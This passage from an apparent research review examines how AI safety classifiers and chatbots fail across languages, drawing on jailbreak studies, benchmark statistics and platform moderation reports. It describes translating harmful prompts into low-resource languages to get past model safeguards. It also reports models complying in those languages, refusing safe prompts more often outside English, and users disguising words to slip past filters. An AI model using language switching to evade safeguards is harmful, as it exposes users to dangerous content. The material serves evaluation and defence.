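A harmful request does damage only if the classifier passes it and the guarded model answers it. If the two fail independently, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is the classifier's miss rate times the rate at which the guarded model complies. In the Southeast Asian test described above, the 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard missed 10% of harmful prompts in English and 66% in Tamil. If the guarded model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Tamil, then 0.5% of harmful requests would get a harmful answer in English and 6.6% in Tamil. The Tamil share would be about 13 times as large, although the guarded model is only twice as likely to comply in Tamil. The true shares would probably be higher in both languages, because an oddly worded request may get past both models.

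A guarded model that cannot follow a request in Burmese will often give a useless answer, which does little harm, but a classifier with the same weakness may let the request through, as the small PolyGuard did with 87% of harmful Burmese prompts. The risk is greatest where the guarded model understands the language well and the classifier does not. This risk can also grow if a company switches to a guarded model that is better at Burmese but keeps its old classifier.

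Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) applies a similar idea to filters. A light classifier receives the same input as the guarded model but does far less computation on it, so some harms may be detectable only by the guarded model. Both arguments apply to a small classifier in front of a large multilingual model, though neither is specific to language.

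To measure this mismatch directly, researchers would have to send the same prompts in each language to a classifier and a guarded model, then count the prompts that the classifier passes and the model answers harmfully. Jailbreak studies generally report only the final answer. Results for the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 give a rough idea of how large the mismatch could be. On the same harmful Tamil prompts, the 1-billion-parameter version missed 73% and the 8-billion version missed 31%, so the larger model caught at least 42% of the prompts that the smaller one missed, measured as a share of all the prompts. In English, the figure is at least 6%. Both models are classifiers, though, so this doesn't show how a chatbot would have answered.

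### The 2023 studies and later retests

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English prompts and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In English, under 1% of the prompts got past its safeguards, while 79% did so in at least one of the low-resource languages tried. The rate in any single low-resource language was lower. In high-resource languages, the rate stayed below 15%, according to a review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). GPT-4 understood the low-resource languages well enough to produce harmful content in them.

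*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. It tested models with the prompts alone and with an added instruction meant to defeat the safeguards. Even without that instruction, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

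Later tests with plain translations found much lower rates. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts, but to 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap is real, but each of the five languages drew only five to eight unsafe answers, too few to rank them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found single translated prompts ineffective against five commercial chatbots in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The 79% rate from 2023 is therefore not a reliable estimate for current models.

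### A test of 61 model configurations

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the causes. The researchers sent MultiJail's prompts in all ten languages to commercial models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They counted each model at each temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a separate configuration. They collected ten answers to every prompt from each of the 61 configurations, about 1.9 million answers in total. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe.

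A plain failure rate cannot show whether an unsafe answer is due to the model, the language or the particular prompt. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the "students" are model configurations, and the "questions" are harmful prompts that they should refuse. The formula is:

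P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the configuration's overall ability to answer harmful prompts safely.
- δ adjusts that ability for one language. It is negative if the configuration is weaker there than in English.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to all prompts, for all configurations.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond what the other terms predict.
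- α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 1 and a configuration's ability exceeds a prompt's English difficulty by 3. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(3), or about 95%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the difference falls from 3 to 2. The probability of a safe answer falls to about 88%, so the rate of unsafe answers rises from about 5% to 12%. Half of the fall from 3 to 2 comes from this one prompt being unusually hard in Swahili.

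Different values could fit the same answers. If all prompts were harder in Swahili, either one high γ or hundreds of high τ values could account for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, kept τ for these prompts close to zero, and used a statistical assumption that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero. This makes the separate terms easier to interpret, but they depend more on modelling choices than the failure rates do.

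The failure rates differed greatly between families, and so did the effect of language.

| Family | Unsafe answers, by configuration | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | all 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | none |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | all 16 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models tended to follow the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because the configurations are not independent. For example, the four DeepSeek configurations appear to be a single model at four settings. That model fails only 3% of the time overall, which leaves little room for differences between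 languages.

MultiJail's prompts were all first written in English, so they might be more effective in that language. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because 22 of 53 configurations also failed most in English on XSafety. But XSafety's prompts are translations too. The configurations that failed most in English also differed between the two benchmarks, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok on XSafety, so the reversal depends on the prompts as well as the model.

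### Did the models refuse, or fail to understand?

A model that misunderstands a harmful request in Bengali may answer with something harmless, which the grader would count as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only model family where they saw signs of it. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, separate Grok's genuine responses from answers that showed it had misunderstood. Only 2.2% showed misunderstanding, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than 1%. The failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in each of the low-resource languages. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from configurations that failed most in English, and found that the models complied in detail in English but gave short refusals in the low-resource languages.

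The check makes it likely that Grok does refuse more often in Bengali than in English, but a small classifier in front of Grok may still miss more harmful prompts in Bengali.

The models also gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages. If a model answers a prompt unsafely one time in ten, testers who send the prompt once will usually record the answer as safe, while testers who send it ten times have a 65% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer.

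### How much does translation quality matter?

Poor translation explained little of the differences. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures. Translations with better scores tended to have a slightly lower τ, but the correlation was only about −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali correlated even more weakly with τ (−0.01).

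A few bad translations still had large effects. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 as poor or unintelligible, and their average τ was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. Six of the 50 most extreme values of τ came from severe mistranslations, including one that turned a question about car theft into one about warming up a car. The low correlation also comes from a test that human translators prepared, so it is weak evidence about machine translation into a language like Ewe, where errors may be much more common.

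Even a good translation can change how a request comes across. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. In five of these, the request seemed less threatening or less specific than in English, or differed in formality. Prompts about theft and weapons had higher values of τ than prompts about discrimination. The share of prompts that were unusually hard, beyond the language's general difficulty, was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

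These prompt-level differences matter more than the language alone. Zhang and colleagues tested how well several methods could predict whether an answer would be safe, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language alone scored 0.53, the full formula scored 0.94, and the formula without τ scored 0.89. An average failure rate for Swahili is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a particular request in Swahili.

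### Ten models in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covered far more languages, testing ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone's measure starts with the prompts that a model answered safely in English and gives the share of them that it answered unsafely in translation:

bypass rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in translation / prompts safe in English

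Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 prompts in English and 35 in Hausa, and 15 prompts draw unsafe answers in both. The rate of unsafe answers rises by 15 percentage points. The bypass rate measures only failures that appear in translation, so it leaves out the 20 prompts that already failed in English. Of the remaining 80, 20 became unsafe in Hausa, which gives a bypass rate of 25%. The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

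A bypass rate above zero does not prove that a model is less safe in the other language. Suppose a model answers every prompt unsafely one time in five, at random, in both English and Hausa. It would then give unsafe answers in Hausa to 20% of the prompts it had answered safely in English, even though it is equally safe in both languages. Sending the English prompts a second time would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

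Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same project, reports that the share of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the models that worsened most and by 6 to 9 points in others. Some models changed by less than 6 points because they were unsafe in every language, including English. Migone works for Welo Data, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells such evaluations.

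The company used commercial machine translation and an automatic grader on more than 210,000 answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, two large African families, than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, 29% to 32% would be unsafe in the African languages.

Machine translation may be responsible for part of that pattern. Migone found that the order of the language families was broadly the same for all models, but was confounded with translation degeneracy (breakdowns such as garbled or repeated text). Since every model received the same translations, bad ones could make the same languages look unsafe for all of them. But the models also differed in how much worse they did in each family, and those differences remained after all of Migone's controls. Identical translations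 cannot easily explain them, so there is stronger evidence for differences between models than for a universal ranking of languages.

The ranking of models was also unstable. Migone calculated the bypass rate with three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes even though their answers stayed the same.

In a made-up example, Model A answers 90 of 100 prompts safely in English, and 27 of them become unsafe in translation, a bypass rate of 30%. Model B answers only 60 safely in English, and 15 become unsafe, or 25%, so B looks better. But if only 12 of A's 27 failures are on the 60 prompts that both models answered safely in English, A's rate on those prompts is 20%, lower than B's. A's overall rate is higher because it also refused harder prompts in English, which gave it more chances to fail in translation. An operator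 should therefore be wary of choosing a guarded model by its position in such a ranking.

### Refusal signals in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined the internal workings of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rather than mainly grading their answers. They used Google Translate to translate an English set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question adapted to local culture.

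A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model. Oppong and colleagues took the average hidden state for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Earlier research had linked this difference, r_en, to refusals. They calculated the corresponding difference, r_L, in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

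retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A value of 100% means the full English signal is present, 0% means none of it is, and a negative value means harmful prompts shift the hidden state in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for the direct translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
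|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused harmful requests relatively well in Swahili. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results, so local references were not the main obstacle.

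It is less clear what these signals mean for users. Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the African language. The average was about 1%, and they conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can refuse in other words, and the calculation misses refusals in an unexpected language. The two measures also give conflicting results for Hausa, which retained the least signal overall but had the highest refusal probability, at 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other languages.

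Many answers were also too broken to count as either refusals or help. Native speakers found repetition, copied prompts, sudden changes of language and corrupted Amharic script. But in at least one case, Mistral gave a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so poor understanding of the language cannot explain every failure.

One part of this experiment comes close to testing a small classifier. Oppong and colleagues trained a simple probe on the hidden states to separate harmful from harmless English prompts, much like the classification layer on an encoder. The probe worked well in English but often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. A classifier whose safety training is only in English could fail the same way, even if it is built on a model with some knowledge of Hausa.

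### Why the results disagree

The models differ in which languages they handle badly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) lists failure rates for several open models before extra safety training. Olmo's rate was 44.8% in Arabic and 6.5% in Amharic, while Llama's was 7.1% in Arabic and 25.0% in Amharic. A study of either model alone would therefore rank the two languages in the wrong order for the other. Olmo's rate in Amharic may be low only because its comprehension of the language is too poor for it to give a harmful answer.

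The choice of languages also matters. MultiJail's low-resource languages include Swahili and Javanese, which have tens of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online. Migone's 78 languages include many that are much harder to translate into and that models handle less well. So Zhang and colleagues' finding that translation quality hardly matters is compatible with Migone's finding that it is a serious confound.

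The choice of measure can change which language looks safer, even for the same answers. Grok's raw failure rate is almost 10 percentage points lower in Bengali than in English. Migone's bypass rate for those answers could range from 0% to about 16%, depending on how many of the same prompts failed in both languages. The bypass rate could never show that Bengali was safer, because it ignores prompts that got unsafe answers in English and safe ones in translation.

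The graders are another source of disagreement. Two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 93% to 97% of the 300 answers that Zhang and colleagues checked. Native speakers took part only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the check relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages. Oppong and colleagues considered language models too unreliable to use as graders for the languages they studied. Even a few grading errors matter when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of safe Javanese answers as unsafe, a true failure rate of 3% will be measured as almost 8%.

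Most of these studies also leave out false refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a model that refused harmful prompts about equally often in most languages. The model also refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English, but between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages.

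## What is known about moderation systems in use?

The tests described so far used prompts that researchers chose, and most of the classifiers were open models that no major platform is known to run. Social media platforms have much richer data, because they classify billions of real posts and see which decisions users contest. European Union (EU) law requires the largest platforms to publish some of this data by language. For languages outside the EU, the evidence comes mainly from interviews, surveys, and one review for which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shared internal data.

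### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 15 requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these figures down by each official language of the member states and to report how many human moderators they have for each language.

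At first, platforms chose their own measures and formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, and the first reports to use them cover July to December 2025. Platforms now have to give accuracy, precision and recall for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Arabic and Ukrainian are not among these languages, although millions of people in the EU speak them.

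Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. But these records don't have to include the post's language, as *Trading nuance for scale?*, an article on the Act, points out. Outsiders therefore can't use the database to count the Maltese posts a platform removed.

### German, Maltese and Irish on Facebook

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, the last period before the new templates. It measures accuracy by the automation overturn rate, the percentage of posts acted on by automated systems that Meta later restored. The table shows nine of the 24 languages.

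| Language | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| French | 15.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The rate is not consistently worse for small languages. Maltese has the highest rate of all 24 languages, but Irish, which Joshi and colleagues put in the same resource class, has the third lowest. The German rate is almost three times the Irish rate.

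Meta's published overturn rate is lower for Irish than for German, but its systems are unlikely to work that much better in Irish. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, because some restored posts were not removed by mistake and some mistakes are never corrected. If a fifth of automated removals were wrong in both languages, and Meta reversed 90% of the mistakes in German but 30% of those in Irish, the overturn rates would be 18% and 6%, close to the published figures. Meta may reverse fewer mistakes in Irish because Irish speakers appeal less often, or because it has fewer reviewers who can recognize a mistake in Irish.

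People in some countries seem more willing to contest moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles users' disputes with platforms, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. Davies (2026) reports that complaints about hate speech came mainly from France, Belgium and Italy.

The kind of content in each language also affects the overturn rate. Across all EU languages, users complained about 396,344 removals for adult nudity, and Meta restored 218,366 posts, or 55%. For hateful conduct, it restored 12%. Some restored posts may belong to complaints from an earlier period. A language in which Meta removes more photos for nudity could therefore have a higher overturn rate even if Meta's text classifiers work equally well in every language.

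The rate may be weak evidence about text classifiers, because Meta's automated tools also check images, audio and video, and match posts against content Meta has already banned. These tools made 94% of the removals for nudity, but only 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement, two categories where wording usually matters more.

Meta also gives an overall overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, lower than the rate in any single language on Facebook. That rate probably includes decisions to close accounts. Meta closed about 109 million Facebook accounts in the EU during those six months and restored fewer than 1% of them after complaints. The 4.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often Meta wrongly removes what people write. None of these overturn rates covers harmful posts that the systems missed.

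### Accuracy, precision and recall in the new reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the common format from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor country. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it describes in one place as reporting on 22 languages and in another as reporting by country.

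Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, especially for Irish and Maltese. English is an official language in both Ireland and Malta, and most posts from Ireland are in English, so a classifier could fail completely in Irish with almost no effect on the figure for Ireland.

The platforms' overall figures are also hard to compare.

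| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook can have an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52% because accuracy includes every harmless post that the system correctly leaves alone. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful. With Facebook's recall and precision, the system would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. Those 502 mistakes would give an accuracy of 99.95%. If recall in Maltese were 5%, accuracy would still be 99.9%. Readers therefore cannot tell from accuracy whether a platform misses a larger share of harmful posts in a small language.

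TikTok's recall figure probably leaves out most of the harm the platform misses, which makes it less useful. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of their decisions later proved correct. These numbers match TikTok's figures for recall and precision, so its "recall" seems to be the automated share of the violations it acted on. If its classifier missed a threat in Maltese and nobody reported it, the threat would not count as a miss.

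YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' posts must also come from an unusual way of counting, since it is hard to believe that its systems catch almost every bad advertisement but almost no bad videos.

Even one company's figures can conflict. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reports that its removals worldwide had a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and describes about one removal in ten as a mistake. Its European report for an overlapping period gives 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. The two reports cover different regions and may cover different kinds of decisions. TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its accuracy in the new format was 91.8% for the second half. The drop is more likely due to a change of definition than to a sudden decline in its systems.

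In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024). TikTok said it covered at least one official language of every member state, but English would meet that standard in both Malta and Ireland. By the first half of 2026, it had 3,738 moderators, and automated systems made 94.1% of removals with no human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If none of a platform's moderators know a language, it may have nobody on staff who can spot the classifier's mistakes in that language.

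### Four languages outside the EU

No comparable law covers speakers of Tamil or Quechua. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages in South America. Over 18 months, researchers at their employer, the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed users, moderators, company staff and language technology experts, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The comparison builds on separate reports for each language, including Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* and *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (both 2024).

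In the survey, 58% of Tamil respondents reported having posts removed or restricted, compared with 42% of Quechua respondents, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic respondents and 22% of Kiswahili respondents. The published percentages imply that each group had at least 111 people, so the difference between Tamil and Kiswahili respondents is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the removals were surely correct, so these percentages are not false alarm rates. Kiswahili respondents most often attributed their removals to breaking the platform's rules, while Tamil respondents most often suspected an attempt to silence them. The survey had no English-speaking group for comparison, and some Quechua speakers post mainly in Spanish.

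In interviews, Tamil users described caste slurs that stayed online after they reported them. American platforms' rules did not name caste as a ground for harassment, so moderators had no clear rule to apply. Tamil users also believed that platforms removed lawful posts about politicians, and some put spaces or asterisks into words to get past the filters. One user reported harassing messages without success, then posted screenshots of them, which the platform removed.

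In Quechua, the main problem was that moderation missed harmful posts. Former moderators described rules that companies had translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. The moderators left some abusive posts online because the abusive terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. One company's representative told the researchers that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some users deliberately wrote in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same statement in Spanish. Quechua speakers may therefore be freer to speak but less protected from abuse.

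Moderators often reviewed posts in language varieties they didn't know well. Companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Moderators had to process 700 to 1,000 items a day. Their mistakes can also affect the classifiers, because Meta and other companies use moderators' decisions as training labels. If a Tunisian moderator misreads a Gulf expression as a threat, the classifier may learn to flag it.

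Training data was also a problem. Experts told Elswah and colleagues that there were few datasets of Arabic in Latin letters, and that Tamil datasets contained too much formal text and too little of the mixed Tamil and English that people type. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the four languages. They too describe automated moderation as struggling in these languages.

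Some newer research compares local languages with English more directly. In a 2026 special issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, Gamage and colleagues found that deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) in South Asian languages stayed online after people reported them, while platforms removed similar ones in English. But this finding is about how platforms handle user reports, which may not involve a text classifier.

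### Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew

The most detailed outside review of a platform's moderation covers Meta's handling of posts during two weeks of violence between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021. The Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended investigating whether the company treated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, which advises companies on sustainability and human rights. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, examined internal data and individual cases, and published its findings in September 2022.

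Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Its systems also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organizations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. More harmful posts stayed up in Hebrew, mainly because Meta lacked that classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found wrongful removals and missed harmful posts in both languages.

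A classifier can therefore lead to more wrongful removals of posts in a language, while the lack of one leaves its speakers exposed to more abuse. BSR also suggested that Meta's classifiers might make more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic than in other Arabic dialects, and that some posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. It presented both as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

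BSR could not calculate miss rates, because nobody knew how much harmful content people had posted in either language. Some serious mistakes did not involve classifiers. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after finding the name of an armed group, the Al Aqsa Brigade, on a US government list. Many people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

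Meta (2025) says in its final update that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations by June 2025. In November 2024, the company launched a system that detects the dialect of Arabic posts and sends them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce mistakes but gives no error rates from before or after the change. The system could misidentify a dialect and send a post to the wrong moderator.

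Meta decided to take no further action on four recommendations. One was to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. Another was to give users more specific reasons when it penalizes them. Without a specific reason, users may find it harder to tell whether a classifier mislabeled their post and to appeal.

### What companies disclose about languages and size

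AI developers who release safety classifiers usually publish the models' sizes and supported languages, as the Qwen Team does for Qwen3Guard and Bansal and Mishra do for CREST. But the training data may include very little text in a listed language, and developers often publish only scores averaged over many languages.

Platforms disclose even less about their own classifiers. Meta says that some of its automated tools support specific languages while others work in any language, but does not list them. The evidence from real platforms shows that speakers of different languages get unequal service, but because platforms rarely publish the size of their classifiers, it does not show that small models are the cause. A large classifier could make the same mistakes if it learned from labels by moderators who didn't know the dialect, or if it applied rules that ignore caste.

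Platforms are also changing the models they use. In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, announces a study of how platforms should use large language models for moderation. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It sees better moderation in low-resource languages as a potential benefit, but warns that these models also handle sarcasm, humor and coded language poorly. In some communities that Elswah and colleagues studied, users often write in coded language, such as a watermelon emoji for Palestine.

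The Oversight Board has asked for research on low-resource languages and for comparisons between new language models and existing classifiers. It also wants advice on which posts platforms should send to each system and which to human reviewers. That choice matters to Quechua speakers if a small classifier still selects the posts that the language model checks.

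## Which tests reveal a language gap, and which hide it?

The same classifier can show a wide language gap, a narrow one or a reversed one, depending on how researchers build the test. Llama Guard 4's high score in Tamil, described above, came from a test in which three quarters of the messages were harmful. The choice of translator, threshold or sample size can distort results just as much.

### Translated prompts

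Most multilingual safety tests start from English prompts, and a bad translation can make a harmful prompt harmless. In MultiJail, a question about car theft became one about warming up a car. Zhang and colleagues also list a prompt about drugging a drink that became one about stealing it. When a classifier correctly passes such a prompt, the result is still scored as a miss. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and passes 95% of harmless ones. If translation makes 5% of the harmful prompts harmless, the measured miss rate will be about 14% (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 95%), and the language gap will look wider than it is.

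Proofreading catches many such errors. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, reports that proofreaders changed 15.5% of the machine translations in a first round and 3.4% in a second. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes LinguaSafe, a benchmark that combined machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human correction. This process cut the error rate in Bengali from 71% to 12%.

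A fluent machine translation can instead hide a gap. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that choose between fixed options and give a probability for each. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters and most of the tasks are unrelated to safety, but the experiment isolates the effect of translation because the models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. On a reading test, accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% in the human translations and 97.7% in the machine ones, so machine translation reduced the measured gap from 4.7 points to 1.1. In Tamil, it reduced the gap from 15.3 points to 6.2.

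Accuracy was higher on the machine translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. Du and colleagues think language models stay closer to the English wording than human translators do, which makes the text easier for other models.

The choice of translator can change which language looks worst. Across all tasks, the models lost slightly more accuracy in Tamil than in Swahili. But on the safety tasks, they lost 15 points in Swahili and only 5 in Tamil, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones.

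Even an accurately translated test still covers the harms that its English authors had in mind. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead derives 25 kinds of harm for each country from that country's institutions, platforms and laws. Tests of guarded models suggest that local detail matters. In *TukaBench* (2026), culturally grounded prompts in African languages drew harmful answers more often than directly translated ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* also reports that localized prompts exposed failures that translated ones missed.

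But native prompts don't always show a wider gap than translated ones. In Tasawong and colleagues' Southeast Asian benchmark, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 5.7 points lower than in English on translated prompts and 6.1 points lower on prompts that native speakers wrote about local subjects. The two results are probably close because fluent speakers had corrected the translations. Without an English version of each native prompt, researchers cannot tell whether a classifier struggles with the language or with the subject.

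### Tests with only harmful prompts

If every item in a test is harmful, every flagged item is truly harmful, so precision is always 1. With R for recall, the formula for F1 becomes:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

Such a test hides false alarms, and its F1 scores understate differences between good classifiers. If recall is 0.9 in English and 0.8 in Hausa, F1 is 0.95 and 0.89, so a 10-point gap in miss rates becomes a 6-point gap in F1.

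MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts. On this test, the 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard had F1 scores of 94.4 in English and 73.6 in the other languages, a gap of 21 points. If all the prompts counted as harmful, it missed about 11% of them in English and 42% in the other languages, a gap of 31 points.

Mustafa and Wu give an extreme example of what a test that uses only harmful prompts can hide. Some filters block any text that a language model finds improbable, because certain jailbreaks look like gibberish. In one study, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages. They would have seemed to protect Bengali speakers very well if they had been tested only on harmful prompts.

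### Multilingual HateCheck

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tests hate speech classifiers on 34 specific functions, such as recognizing direct threats and not flagging people who condemn hate speech. Native-speaking experts wrote 36,582 short cases in ten languages, starting from English cases but changing the slurs, idioms and targeted groups to suit each language. Three native speakers then reviewed each case.

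Röttger and colleagues ran the test on a small classifier built on XLM-R and fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. On other posts from the same three datasets, the classifier had F1 scores between 73 and 85, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. The test revealed weaknesses that those scores did not show. The table shows the percentage of test cases that the classifier labelled correctly.

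| Kind of statement | Correct label | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | hateful | 85.0 | 84.3 | 88.6 | 76.4 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 76.9 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Praise for a protected group | harmless | 47.6 | 40.0 | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| Denial of a hateful statement | harmless | 17.9 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Condemnation of hate speech | harmless | 9.6 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 44.9 |

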